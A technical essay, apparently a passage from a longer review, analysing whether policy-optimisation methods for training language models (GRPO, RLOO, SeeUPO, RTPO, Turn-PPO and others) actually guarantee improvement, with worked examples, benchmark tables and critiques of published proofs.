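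Length differs between answers to the same prompt, so this is an action-dependent error. It can reverse a ranking even with unlimited samples. In the example of the sum, suppose every answer that begins with "Pair" has 200 tokens, while answers that begin with "Add" have 100 tokens if they are right and 1,000 if they are wrong. After division by length, the average estimates for the first token are:

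- "Pair": (0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.5) / 200 = 0.0015
- "Add": 0.4 × 0.5 / 100 − 0.6 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.0017

The expected update at this token therefore makes "Add" more likely, although choosing "Add" halves the chance of success. The long wrong answers, which should count against "Add", contribute little to the update.

Liu, Chen and colleagues removed both divisions and called the result Dr. GRPO. They compared it with GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH problems. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly. Dr. GRPO stopped this growth and made wrong answers much shorter without reducing accuracy. The comparison does not separate the effects of the two divisions, because Dr. GRPO removes both at once, but the change in length is what we would expect from removing the length division.

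This bias is unrelated to the missing critic. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of PPO, including the one used for Open-Reasoner-Zero. All five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's published objective does not. Conclusions about an algorithm's published objective may therefore not apply to its implementations.

GSPO also weights answers by length, because the exponent in its probability ratio divides the gradient at the old policy by the number of tokens. The proofs of Theorems 8 and 9 use the ratio without this exponent, so they do not cover GSPO as Zheng and colleagues published it.

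If answers are either right or wrong, a different argument shows that the exact update of published GSPO still can't make the policy worse. Suppose the update lowered the total probability of right answers to some prompt. Then at least one right answer became less likely, and at least one wrong answer became more likely. Clipping doesn't keep the objective from rising when these changes are reversed, so moving a little probability from that wrong answer back to that right one would raise the clipped objective, which means the update didn't maximize it.

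This argument uses only the signs of the estimates, so neither the standard deviation nor the length affects it. But it fails if rewards can take more than two values, or if the network can't change the probability of one answer without changing others.

### Groups in which all answers get the same score

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when training ignores groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.1 and groups of eight answers, about 43% of the groups contain no right answer. In the remaining groups, the mean score averages 0.176, so on average the baseline is too high by 0.076 and the advantages are too low by the same amount.

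They prove that such estimates are on average too low for prompts with a success rate below one half and too high for those above it. If the success rate is below 1/G, the estimates are too low in every group with mixed scores, because even one right answer makes the group's mean score at least 1/G. Dividing by the standard deviation does not remove the bias.

The bias exists, but it does not distort the expected gradient. The ignored groups would have contributed nothing because all their advantages are zero, so leaving them out raises the average baseline without changing the sum of the contributions. If the training program replaces these groups with groups for other randomly chosen prompts, every prompt's expected contribution grows by the same factor. Prompts would get unequal weights only if the program kept resampling the same prompt until its scores were mixed. Yang and colleagues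 also state that the error averages to zero over all groups.

One group proposes a correction that strengthens the training signal from hard prompts, and it improved GRPO and its variants on five mathematics benchmarks. But Liu, Chen and colleagues argue that GRPO already gives hard prompts too much weight. Both groups may be right about their own experiments, because the best weights for fast learning can differ from those that follow the average success rate most closely.

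### The proof for RLOO

RLOO does not use clipping or divide by the standard deviation or the length, so it avoids these problems. According to Theorem 5, it improves the policy at every update and converges if there is no discounting. The first step of the proof, that the expected gradient equals the true gradient, is correct.

The second step mistakenly treats REINFORCE as mirror learning with zero drift and no limit on the neighbourhood. That combination is policy iteration, whereas REINFORCE only takes a step along the gradient. Kuba and colleagues describe gradient-step methods as approximating policy iteration, provided the step is small enough. The mirror learning theorem guarantees improvement for an exact maximisation, so it does not apply to a gradient step.

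Ge and colleagues' result for REINFORCE without division is a sounder basis for the claim. It guarantees improvement at every step, with a stated step size, but only under the conditions given earlier, which include exact gradients. It also shows only that the gradient approaches zero, since a policy with limited parameters may settle at a suboptimal point.

Sampling weakens the claim further. Suppose RLOO trains the model from the sum example on one group of four answers, and the policy's only parameter is the log-odds of starting with "Pair". The update moves this parameter in the right direction 48% of the time, in the wrong direction 9% of the time, and not at all in the remaining 43%, for example when all four answers begin with the same token. The average over these outcomes is the correct gradient up to sampling error, so small steps raise the expected reward on average, but it is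 impossible to guarantee that the reward never falls.

Knowing the prompt's exact value would not help much. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that the variance of the group-based gradient matches that of an "oracle" estimator in the limit of large groups. The extra error from estimating the baseline shrinks as 1/G², where G is the group size, which is faster than the rest of the error. With right-or-wrong scoring and groups of eight, using the exact value instead of estimating it from the other seven answers would reduce the variance of a single advantage by one eighth.

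The same paper finds that GRPO's gradient is biased when training reuses a batch, because GRPO corrects each token with that token's ratio alone. An exact correction would also account for how likely the new policy is to produce the preceding tokens. PPO has the same limitation. This limitation does not conflict with mirror learning, whose objective uses states from the old policy and still guarantees improvement.

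### Scores that depend on the other answers

A baseline cancels out of the expected gradient only if it does not depend on the action. The mean of the other answers' scores meets this condition when a program checks each answer separately. It does not meet it when an answer's score depends on the rest of its group, for example when a judge ranks the answers or a bonus rewards variety.

Suppose each answer's score is the share of the other answers in its group that it beats. The mean score of every group is then one half, however good the answers are, so no policy can raise the expected score and the true gradient is zero. GRPO still gives the winners positive advantages and the losers negative ones, so the policy keeps changing. The designer may well want this, but the training is no longer maximising the expected score.

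*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) shows that, with such rewards, GRPO's update is sometimes not a positive multiple of the true gradient. It offers an unbiased replacement. For each answer, the method recalculates the other answers' scores as if that answer had never been written, and the mean of those scores is a valid baseline. To follow the true gradient, the method also credits the answer with any change it caused in the others' scores. In the ranking example, this gives every answer an advantage of exactly zero.

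## What happens when the model acts over several turns?

When a whole answer counts as one action, the prompt is the only state, and a group of sampled answers is enough to estimate the prompt's value. An agent that calls tools or talks to a user passes through many states, and the group's mean reward estimates the value of only the first. According to Zhang, agents typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns, often process 100,000 to 500,000 tokens, and usually receive a reward only at the end, for success or failure.

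The environment adds its own randomness. A search may return different pages on different runs, a server may fail, and the text the agent reads may leave out facts that determine what happens next. The same response to the same text can therefore lead to very different scores.

The average for the starting prompt also becomes a worse guide as a run goes on. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *RTPO*, show this by splitting a run's score, minus the average score, into separate parts for each turn. Suppose an agent completes a task half the time. In turn 3 it deletes a file it needs, which cuts its chance of success to 5%. In turn 8 it finds a partial backup, which raises the chance to 15%, but the run fails anyway. The advantage estimate for turn 8 is 0 − 0.5 = −0.5, made up of:

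- −0.45 because the state was already bad (0.05 − 0.5)
- +0.10 for the turn itself (0.15 − 0.05)
- −0.15 for what happened afterwards (0 − 0.15)

So a good turn gets the same penalty as the mistake in turn 3. The −0.45 offset depends only on the state, so it cancels in the expected gradient but not in a batch that visits the state only once.

### How SeeUPO updates the turns

Hu and colleagues conclude that no existing algorithm keeps its guarantee over several turns without a critic. They propose SeeUPO, which treats each turn as a separate agent in a team. Agent t sees the task and the earlier turns and writes the response for turn t, and every agent receives the run's final reward. This lets Hu and colleagues use heterogeneous-agent mirror learning (HAML), which extends the mirror learning theorem to teams whose members update one at a time.

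Each round of training has five steps:

1. The model makes eight complete runs at each task. The advantage of a run is its reward minus the mean reward of the eight.
2. The training program groups the responses by turn and adds empty placeholders for runs that ended early.
3. It updates the model on the last turns with the clipped rule, treating each response as one action and using the run's advantage as Â.
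4. It multiplies each run's advantage by the ratio of the last response's new probability to its old one.
5. It updates the model on the second-to-last turns, using the product from step 4 as Â, and continues in this way back to the first turn.

Written as a formula, step 4 is

M(t) = [ π_new(response t) / π_old(response t) ] · M(t + 1)

where M starts out as the run's advantage and turn t trains on M(t + 1). The ratios carry the improvement in later turns back to earlier ones without any new runs.

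Suppose an agent has two turns to book a meeting. It begins by either checking both people's calendars or guessing a time, each with probability 0.5. A guess earns a reward of 0.5 whatever the agent does next. After checking, the agent can book a free slot for a reward of 1, or misread the calendars and book a busy slot for a reward of 0. It currently books the free slot only 20% of the time. The expected reward is therefore 0.2 for checking, 0.5 for guessing, and 0.35 for the whole task. Updating the first turn now would make checking less likely, even though the best plan begins with checking.

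SeeUPO updates the second turn first. Say this raises the probability of booking the free slot from 0.2 to 0.6. The ratio is then 3 for runs that booked the free slot and 0.5 for runs that booked a busy one. Over all the runs that began with checking, M now averages

0.2 × 3 × 0.65 + 0.8 × 0.5 × (−0.35) = 0.25

For guessing, it is still 0.15. The update to the first turn now favours checking by 0.1, which is the difference between checking's new value of 0.6 and guessing's value of 0.5.

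### The proof on a two-turn task

Hu and colleagues prove that SeeUPO converges to the best possible policy. They use backward induction, which means solving the last decision first and then working back. In the booking example, the argument runs as follows:

1. HAML guarantees that no update lowers the expected reward. As in the mirror learning proof, it follows that the updates leave any limiting policy unchanged.
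2. Suppose that under this limiting policy the agent still sometimes booked a busy slot after checking. The free slot would then have a positive advantage, so the update would shift some probability to it, which contradicts step 1. So the agent always books the free slot.
3. Checking is now worth 1 and guessing 0.5. By the same argument, the agent always checks.

Step 2 has a gap, because it needs runs in which the agent checks the calendars. If the agent always guesses, there is no data on what happens after checking, so the second turn can't improve. The first turn won't change either, as long as checking is worth only 0.2. The policy then stays at 0.5, although 1 is possible. The theorem requires every task to have a positive chance of being sampled, but the proof also requires every sequence of earlier turns to keep occurring. A language model rarely gives a response a probability of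 exactly zero, but if it checks 1% of the time, there is a 92% chance that eight runs will include no check.

Small updates can push a policy towards this trap. The later turns are optimal only once training has converged, although Hu and colleagues write that they are already optimal when an earlier turn updates. Suppose each update changes a probability by a fifth of its current value, in line with their clipping setting of 0.2. After one update, the agent books the free slot 24% of the time, and checking is still worse than guessing. Checking becomes better only after six updates to the second turn. The first five rounds lower the probability of checking from 50% to 16%.

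The reverse order may also matter less for the guarantee than Hu and colleagues suggest. In the last turn, SeeUPO compares a run's score with the average for the whole task, so its estimate contains the same kind of offset that they say breaks GRPO's guarantee. The exact clipped update tolerates this offset, so by the performance difference lemma it improves the policy even if all turns update at once. The benefit of the reverse order is speed. With exact updates of unlimited size, one backward pass finds the best policy for any number of turns, whereas updating T turns together can take T passes.

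### What the theorem assumes about the estimates and the model

The global-optimality theorem assumes that "the advantage function is accurately estimated". Hu and colleagues argue that SeeUPO meets this condition because the group mean gives unbiased estimates. But unbiased estimates are accurate only on average over many samples, and SeeUPO uses eight runs per task. If the agent solves a task 5% of the time, all eight runs fail in about two thirds of the groups, and the model learns nothing from them. Qwen2.5-14B, one of the two models in the experiments, started with an average score of 4.8% on one benchmark.

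Each response also has only one continuation, so the estimate of its value is noisy. In the booking example, checking is worth 0.2, but a single run gives either 0 or 1. The carried ratios can add to this noise. Runs in the experiments had at most ten steps, so the first turn's advantage can include nine ratios. If each ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, their product can be anywhere from 0.13 to 5.2, and a few runs may dominate the update.

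The proof relies on plain probability ratios to reweight the runs correctly. Hu and colleagues write the ratios that way but say they compute them in a manner similar to GSPO, which takes the geometric mean over tokens. If every token of a 500-token response becomes 1% more likely, the geometric mean is 1.01, while the true ratio is about 145.

HAML also requires a separate policy for each agent, while SeeUPO trains one set of parameters for all turns. In the booking example, the update to the first turn can change how the agent books after checking, even though SeeUPO has just finished training the booking turn. M does not account for this change. Hu and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and argue that a large model has enough capacity to behave differently in different turns. The model may well have that capacity, but an update for one turn can still affect the others.

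Finally, in the theorem, each turn's policy depends only on the task and the agent's own earlier responses, not on the environment's replies. This is harmless if the responses fully determine the replies, as they may in a simulation. If the replies are random, the history must include them, and the backward argument must average over them. The argument still works, but the estimates become noisier.

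### Results on AppWorld and BFCL

Hu and colleagues tested SeeUPO on two benchmarks. The first, AppWorld, is a set of simulated apps that an agent operates by writing code. The second is the multi-turn part of BFCL v4, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. It checks both the agent's function calls and the final state of the system. They trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and Qwen3-14B. The table shows scores in per cent, averaged over four attempts per task.

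| | Qwen2.5: AppWorld | Qwen2.5: BFCL | Qwen2.5: average | Qwen3: AppWorld | Qwen3: BFCL | Qwen3: average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.83 | 25.50 | 15.16 | 20.18 | 40.25 | 30.22 |
| PPO | 40.79 | 44.75 | 42.77 | 35.09 | 43.75 | 39.42 |
| GRPO | 35.53 | 46.25 | 40.89 | 40.35 | 44.50 | 42.43 |
| GSPO | 24.12 | 50.75 | 37.44 | 32.89 | 45.75 | 39.32 |
| SeeUPO | 50.88 | 55.25 | 53.07 | 63.60 | 58.00 | 60.80 |

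SeeUPO came first in all four settings, with the largest lead when Qwen3 trained on AppWorld. Hu and colleagues don't report how much scores vary between repeated training runs. Nearly all the AppWorld scores are consistent with a test set of 57 tasks, which would give a single score a standard error of up to 7 percentage points. Sampling error of that size could explain differences of a few points, but not SeeUPO's 23-point lead over GRPO with Qwen3.

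GRPO and GSPO both collapsed while training Qwen2.5 on AppWorld, but SeeUPO stayed stable in all four settings. Hu and colleagues attribute the collapses to biased advantages and the lack of a guarantee. However, both methods have the same bias and lack the same guarantee in the other three settings, where Hu and colleagues report no collapse.

Because SeeUPO updates turn by turn, its training steps took on average 1.4 to 1.65 times as long as those of the other algorithms. SeeUPO ran on 8 GPUs, like GRPO and GSPO, while PPO needed 16 because of its critic, so SeeUPO used 23–31% less GPU time per training step than PPO.

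### Do the guarantees predict the scores?

Hu and colleagues also trained Qwen3-14B with variants of SeeUPO that differ in update order and in how they rescale the advantages. The standard version uses the reverse order and batch normalisation, which subtracts the batch's mean advantage and divides by its standard deviation. The second column gives each variant's guarantee, according to *SeeUPO*.

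| Variant | Guarantee | AppWorld | BFCL | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard version | Improvement and global optimum | 63.60 | 58.00 | 60.80 |
| Division by each group's standard deviation | None | 62.35 | 58.20 | 60.28 |
| Raw advantages | Improvement and global optimum | 39.91 | 54.25 | 47.08 |
| First turn to last | Improvement only | 56.14 | 54.25 | 55.20 |
| Random order | Improvement only | 33.33 | 51.25 | 42.29 |

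The variant with group normalisation nearly matched the standard version and did far better than raw advantages, which keep the full guarantee. If the guarantees mattered most, the variant with group normalisation should have done worst.

The comparison between raw and batch-normalised advantages is even more telling, because the two are equivalent under the theory. The advantages within each group already add up to zero, so subtracting the batch mean changes nothing, and normalisation only divides the whole batch by one positive number. This division doesn't change which policy maximises the objective, yet the scores differ by nearly 14 points.

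The size of the training signal may explain the difference. If rewards are 0 or 1, their standard deviation is at most 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles the advantages. The penalty for drifting from the reference model stays the same, so it has less relative influence on the update. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to numerical stability. Most of the difference comes from AppWorld, and without repeated runs we can't rule out that one unlucky run accounts for part of it.

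The results for different update orders fit the theory only in part. The reverse order did best, as Hu and colleagues predicted. But the HAML improvement theorem also covers random orders, and for teams in general it requires them to prove that the policies reach an equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing its policy alone. SeeUPO with a random order scored 42.29, almost the same as the 42.43 scored by GRPO, which Hu and colleagues say has no guarantee.

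They attribute the poor result to the random order, which they say breaks the logical chain between turns. This could plausibly explain slow progress in training, since earlier turns then often train against later ones that have yet to improve. But the improvement theorem gives no guarantee about speed, so a method that improves at every step can still be far from the optimum when training ends after 50 or 75 passes through the tasks.

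### A test of SeeUPO by another group

Li, Cao and colleagues used SeeUPO as a baseline for their own algorithm, RTPO. They trained Qwen3-8B to solve mathematics problems and answer factual questions with a calculator and web search. SeeUPO beat GRPO on all eight benchmarks, but by much less than in the original experiments:

| Method | Average score over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Before training | 36.97 |
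| GRPO | 53.71 |
| SeeUPO | 57.68 |
| RTPO | 61.66 |

Li, Cao and colleagues describe RTPO as 10.76% better than SeeUPO. This figure is the difference between the two methods' percentage gains over the untrained model. Comparing their scores directly gives 6.9%.

Their main criticism of SeeUPO is that training recalculates the probabilities of an agent's responses from the full history, although the agent often acted on a shortened or summarised one. The ratio of new to old probability should be 1 before the first update, but on the factual questions SeeUPO's average ratio started at around 0.80 and had reached only 0.89 after 14 steps. A clipping setting of 0.2 puts the lower clipping limit at 0.80, so the average ratio was already around that limit before any training. On mathematics, SeeUPO's ratio stayed close to 1.

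When every method worked from the full history, SeeUPO averaged 76.33 on four mathematics benchmarks, behind ARPO (78.15) and a version of RTPO (79.13) but ahead of TreeGRPO (74.67). ARPO and TreeGRPO both compare runs that branch from a shared beginning. Two of the benchmarks are single years of the AIME competition, with 30 problems each, so a few problems could change this ranking.

RTPO also works from the last turn to the first, but it replaces the carried ratios with new samples. At each turn, it restores the environment to its state at that turn, samples several continuations from the current model, and compares each result with their mean. The comparison therefore contains no offset from earlier turns, and later turns follow the updated policy without any correction.

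RTPO requires more sampling than SeeUPO, and an environment that the program can save and restore. For a ten-turn task with seven continuations per turn, RTPO needs about 395 responses, compared with 80 for SeeUPO with eight runs. Its convergence proof also assumes that later turns stay fixed while an earlier one trains, which is not guaranteed when the turns share model parameters.

### Critics with one prediction per turn

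A critic could make this extra sampling unnecessary if it could predict how well the agent is doing at the start of each turn. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual token-level critic is poorly suited to this. Within a response, each new state adds one token, but the first state after a response adds a whole block of text from the environment. The paper suggests that this mixture makes the critic predict something close to an average.

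Turn-PPO treats each response as one action. The critic makes one prediction at the end of each message from the environment, and GAE runs over turns instead of tokens. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested it on WebShop, the simulated shopping website, and on Sokoban. The table gives average rewards.

| Task and model | GRPO | Token-level PPO | Turn-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
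| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning | Crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

On WebShop, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation or its KL penalty did not prevent the crash. More varied batches only delayed it.

Working with turns instead of tokens also makes values of λ below 1 usable. Li, Zhou and colleagues found that token-level PPO needed γ = λ = 1, while Turn-PPO worked best with γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9. With the Turn-PPO settings, the final reward has a weight of 35% in the first of ten turns, but it would have practically no weight over thousands of tokens.

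*Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) shows that the errors of a turn-level critic follow the same formula as those of a token-level one. Leaving out the harmless offset, the bias at a turn is at most

(1 − λ^k) × the critic's largest error

where k is the number of turns still to come. For the first of ten turns and λ = 0.9, the factor is 0.61, and for the last turn it is zero.

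These results do not show that the turn-level critic is more accurate. Li, Zhou and colleagues did not compare its predictions with sampled values, and Turn-PPO changes the clipping as well as the critic. It clips whole responses, and it clipped them much more often than token-level PPO clipped tokens. The change in clipping alone may have made training more stable.

A turn-level critic can't identify which part of a response was responsible for the result. *VETTA* (2026) therefore trains a critic with two outputs, one for the value of turns and one for the value of tokens, and combines them into a single advantage. On four benchmarks, it had a higher overall success rate than the critic-based and critic-free methods it was compared with.

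*Drowning in Routine* (2026) examines when turn-level credit helps. In many tasks, only a few turns affect the outcome and the rest are routine. A perfect critic gives routine turns an advantage of zero, so they add no noise to the update. An imperfect critic gives them random advantages, and turn-level credit stops helping unless the critic's error is small relative to the share of turns that affect the outcome. This analysis assumes that the critic's errors leave the expected gradient unchanged, and systematic errors in ranking responses would be more harmful.

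The critic can also do harm when a run breaks off early. The formula above assumes that every run reaches its natural end. If the system crashes first, standard GAE fills in the missing reward with the critic's prediction, and the error in that prediction enters the advantage. *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026) trained agents to operate mobile phones and found that they learned faster and succeeded more often when the missing future reward was counted as zero than when GAE relied on the critic, even though zero is usually too low.

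## Which guarantees remain for a real training run?

A developer who trains a language model with PPO, GRPO or SeeUPO can't claim that every update improves it, though some weaker guarantees still hold. The theorems show only that an update would improve the policy if the advantages were exact and the other premises held. The other premises fail too, because an update takes a few gradient steps and doesn't find an exact maximum, all states share the same parameters, and the software that writes the answers gives tokens slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model.

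### How far the reward can fall

One guarantee does not depend on advantages. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, an update can't change the expected reward by more than the total variation distance between the old and new policies. This distance is the share of probability that moves from some complete answers to others. In the worst case, all of it moves from answers with reward 1 to answers with reward 0.

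The distance is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the divergence over whole answers. If this divergence is 0.01, the success rate cannot have fallen by more than 7.1 percentage points. After 15 such updates, the combined limit exceeds 100 points and no longer guarantees anything.

Guaranteeing that an update will increase the reward is much harder. The trust-region argument requires the surrogate objective to rise by more than its possible error. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) calculates bounds on this error for answers of 4,096 tokens when the KL divergence is at most 0.0001 at every token. The classical bound is 1,677, and the paper's new bounds reduce it to 4.1 in a favourable case. The paper calls this result non-vacuous, but the reward can't rise by more than 1, so the surrogate would have to predict an impossible gain before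 the guarantee applied. One of the new bounds is (4/3) · T^1.5 · D_max, for T tokens and a largest token-level divergence of D_max. To reduce this bound to 0.01 for 4,096 tokens, D_max would have to be about 0.00000003.

*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound based on the average divergence. This bound is tighter for long answers but still requires correct advantages.

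### What small gradient steps can promise

Inexact maximisation weakens the theorems even when the policy can change freely in every state. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) proves fast convergence to the optimum for exact updates, but only to a neighbourhood of it for inexact ones.

A different kind of proof starts from the gradient step itself. Let η be the step size and σ² the variance of an unbiased gradient estimate. If the gradient of J changes by at most L per unit of movement in the parameters, then

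average of J(new) ≥ J(old) + η · ‖∇J‖² − (Lη²/2) · (‖∇J‖² + σ²)

The gain is proportional to the step size η and the possible loss to η², so a small enough step raises the expected reward on average. This also holds with shared parameters, because ∇J is the gradient with respect to those parameters. Individual updates can still lower the expected reward, and the success rate on some prompts can fall even when the average over prompts rises.

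A critic with λ below 1 can bias the gradient. Small steps still help on average as long as the bias is smaller than the true gradient, but this condition can fail as training approaches a stationary point, where the true gradient is zero. L, the limit on how quickly the gradient can change, is also unknown for large language models. *Variance-Aware Baselines and Adaptive Learning Rates for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) assumes such a limit but acknowledges that it may not strictly hold in practice.

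With unbiased gradients and these conditions, the usual theorem guarantees that training gets close to a stationary point. According to *Momentum-Based Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), the number of samples REINFORCE needs grows as 1/ε⁴, where ε is the size of the remaining gradient. Halving the gradient therefore takes 16 times as many samples. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) finds the same rate for a language model alignment method, without assuming a particular form of policy.

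A stationary point need not be a good place to stop. As *Sample Complexity of Policy Gradient Finding Second-Order Stationary Points* (2020) points out, it can be a maximum, a minimum or a saddle point. Training can also slow to a crawl far from the optimum, even with exact gradients. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers:

| Reward | Probability before | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|
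| 1 | 5% | 4.7% |
| 0.9 | 75% | 79.3% |
| 0 | 20% | 16.0% |

This is an exact gradient step of size 1, with a separate parameter for each answer. It raises the expected reward from 0.725 to 0.760 but makes the best answer rarer, because the second-best answer is so common that the gradient raises its score much faster than the best answer's.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* constructs a problem in which the initial model gives an optimal answer at least one time in six. REINFORCE makes that answer exponentially rare while the reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover. The paper calls this "coverage collapse". A KL penalty towards the initial model doesn't prevent it. So a run can move away from the best answers even if every update improves the policy.

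Exact mirror descent avoids the problem because its update always raises the best answer's share. The paper approximates this update with gradient steps and a strong KL penalty towards a recent policy, and replaces that policy at regular intervals. It proves that the number of samples and steps needed depends on how often the initial model gives optimal answers. The proof covers models in which only a linear layer is trained, on fixed features.

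### A threshold for the step size

*On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR* (Suk and Duan, 2026) proves a stronger guarantee than convergence to a stationary point, for answers graded only as right or wrong. It defines the gradient gap as the average of ∇ log π over right answers minus the average over wrong ones. This gap points in the same direction as the true gradient. An update moves the parameters by η in a direction w, and its alignment Δμ is the inner product of w and the gap.

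Let p be the success rate. They show that one update changes log(p/(1 − p)) by η · Δμ, with an error of at most (L + 8G²) · η². Here G limits the size of ∇ log π for a whole answer, and L limits how fast it changes with the parameters. If

η ≤ Δμ / (2 · (L + 8G²))

and η is also at most 1/(2√L), the success rate rises by at least half of what the first term predicts, measured in log-odds. If the alignment also adds up without limit over the run, the success rate converges to 100%.

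This theorem doesn't require accurate advantages, only a direction for which Δμ is positive. But a developer would have to know Δμ to choose a safe step, and that requires the true gradient gap. Suk and Duan argue that finite values of G and L exist for a transformer if its parameters stay within a bounded region, but their argument doesn't provide usable values.

They also construct an example in which larger steps drive the success rate to zero although Δμ is always positive. The threshold, which they describe as sharp, is sharp only up to constant factors, since the steps that cause collapse in their example are at least 540 times the largest step that the convergence theorem allows. The example also uses a direction chosen for the proof, which swings back and forth while steadily lowering the right answer's score, so it doesn't show that REINFORCE or GRPO would collapse.

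In Suk and Duan's analysis of single tokens, the safe step is inversely proportional to the length of the answer and proportional to 1 − p, where p is the success rate. GRPO scales correctly with length because it divides by length. But its step is too large by a factor that grows as √(p/(1 − p)), which is 1 at a success rate of 50%, 3 at 90% and about 10 at 99%. Suk and Duan suggest that this may be why training often stalls below 100%. A lower learning rate would also shrink the steps, without the bias caused by dividing each answer by its own length.

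The analysis handles many prompts by treating each prompt as the first part of the answer. Its guarantee then applies to the average success rate across prompts, and one update direction may suit some prompts and not others.

The experiments test only part of this. Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy rose with the accumulated alignment roughly as predicted. They also found the predicted curve in a simulated problem with 100 possible actions, where some contexts improved quickly and others hardly at all. Neither experiment varied the step size to look for a threshold.

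### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Training systems usually generate answers with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. Both load the same weights but round numbers differently and add them in a different order. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found that the two engines' token probabilities differ little on average, but that the difference can reach 1.0 for a few tokens. Many systems also let the inference engine keep generating answers with old weights while the training engine computes new ones.

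With this mismatch, state-only offsets no longer cancel, because ∇ log π averages to zero over the trainer's probabilities but not over the sampler's. In the example of the sum from 1 to 100, suppose the trainer gives "Pair" a probability of 25% and the sampler gives it 26%. The average of ∇ log π is then 0.26 × 0.75 − 0.74 × 0.25 = 0.01, so an offset of −0.5 adds −0.005 to the gradient. This is small compared with the true gradient of 0.075. But if "Pair" raised the chance of success by only 2 percentage points, the true gradient would be about 0.004, so the update would go the wrong way, and collecting more answers would not fix it.

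Li, Zhou and Lan (2026), in *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, compared two corrections for this mismatch. Importance sampling multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the trainer's probability to the sampler's, capped at 2. Score centring subtracts the sampler's average of ∇ log π. They trained Qwen3-0.6B for 40 steps on Countdown, a number puzzle, with either a low-precision sampler or one that kept its initial weights. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

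| Correction | Low-precision sampler | Outdated sampler |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Importance sampling | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centring | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

Accuracy was 8.2% before training and rose to 46.5% when training had no mismatch. Li, Zhou and Lan explain that the rounding differences stay about the same size, while the error from old weights grows because each biased update moves the trainer further from the sampler, which biases the next update more. Even importance sampling does not fully correct the mismatch because, as *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes, it corrects each token but not the text before it.

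PPO's clipping doesn't solve the problem either. If the sampler gives a token a probability of 0.001 and the trainer gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900, and PPO leaves it unclipped when the advantage is negative. Li, Liu and colleagues give this example with the two probabilities swapped, which would make the ratio about 1/900. Their method discards a whole answer if the two distributions differ too much at any token. It kept GRPO stable on Qwen3-8B-Base, but with a threshold of 0.05, which is 500 times the divergence in their numerical example, so the stability can't be credited to the improvement guarantee.

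### Monotonic Inference Policy Improvement

Users receive answers from the inference engine, so a gain in the training engine may not reach them. Liang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Optimizing Training Policies*, propose that training should aim to improve the inference policy at every update. They call this principle Monotonic Inference Policy Improvement. With π for the policy in the training engine and μ for the same weights in the inference engine, the improvement splits into three parts:

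J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(π_old)] + [J(π_old) − J(μ_old)]

Their method handles the last two parts together, by training on the inference engine's answers with capped importance weights. For the first part, it loads the new weights into the inference engine, samples answers to validation prompts and calculates

T̂ = − average of [ ρ · Â ]

Â is an answer's group-relative advantage, and ρ is the geometric mean over the answer's tokens of the trainer's probability divided by the inference engine's. T̂ is negative when the trainer puts relatively more probability on good answers than the inference engine does. If T̂ falls below −c, where c is a small tolerance, the method restores the previous weights.

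Suppose half the validation answers have an advantage of +1 and the other half −1. If the trainer's token probabilities are 0.1% higher on the good answers and 0.1% lower on the bad ones, T̂ is −0.001. For the larger of the two models, the tolerance starts at 0.001 and falls to zero over 100 steps, so the test would soon reject this update. But raising each token's probability by 0.1% makes a 1,000-token answer 2.7 times as likely, so T̂ doesn't measure how much reward is lost.

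The test also never compares the new policy with the old one, so an update that makes the model equally worse in both engines would pass. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee of monotonic improvement.

They tested it with a low-precision inference engine, which makes the mismatch large. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
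|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42 | 50.86 |
| GRPO, ignoring tokens with a large mismatch | 63.42 | 51.73 |
| GRPO with a falling learning rate | 65.66 | 52.23 |
| Importance weights only | 65.36 | – |
| Acceptance test only | 62.81 | – |
| Full method | 66.71 | 53.97 |

On its own, the acceptance test prevented collapse but scored below plain GRPO. The uncorrected updates were poor, so the test mostly kept the old weights. Its signal does seem to carry information, because training stayed stable when the test rejected 53.5% of updates but still collapsed when a control rejected 67% at random. Making the test stricter was not a more reliable way to improve. In one run, the stricter test persistently rejected updates after about 280 steps, and learning stopped at a lower level.

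### Testing instead of proof

A developer can also measure whether the new policy is better, using the inference engine that will serve users. This requires no assumptions about advantages, gradients or shared parameters, but detecting small gains takes very many samples.

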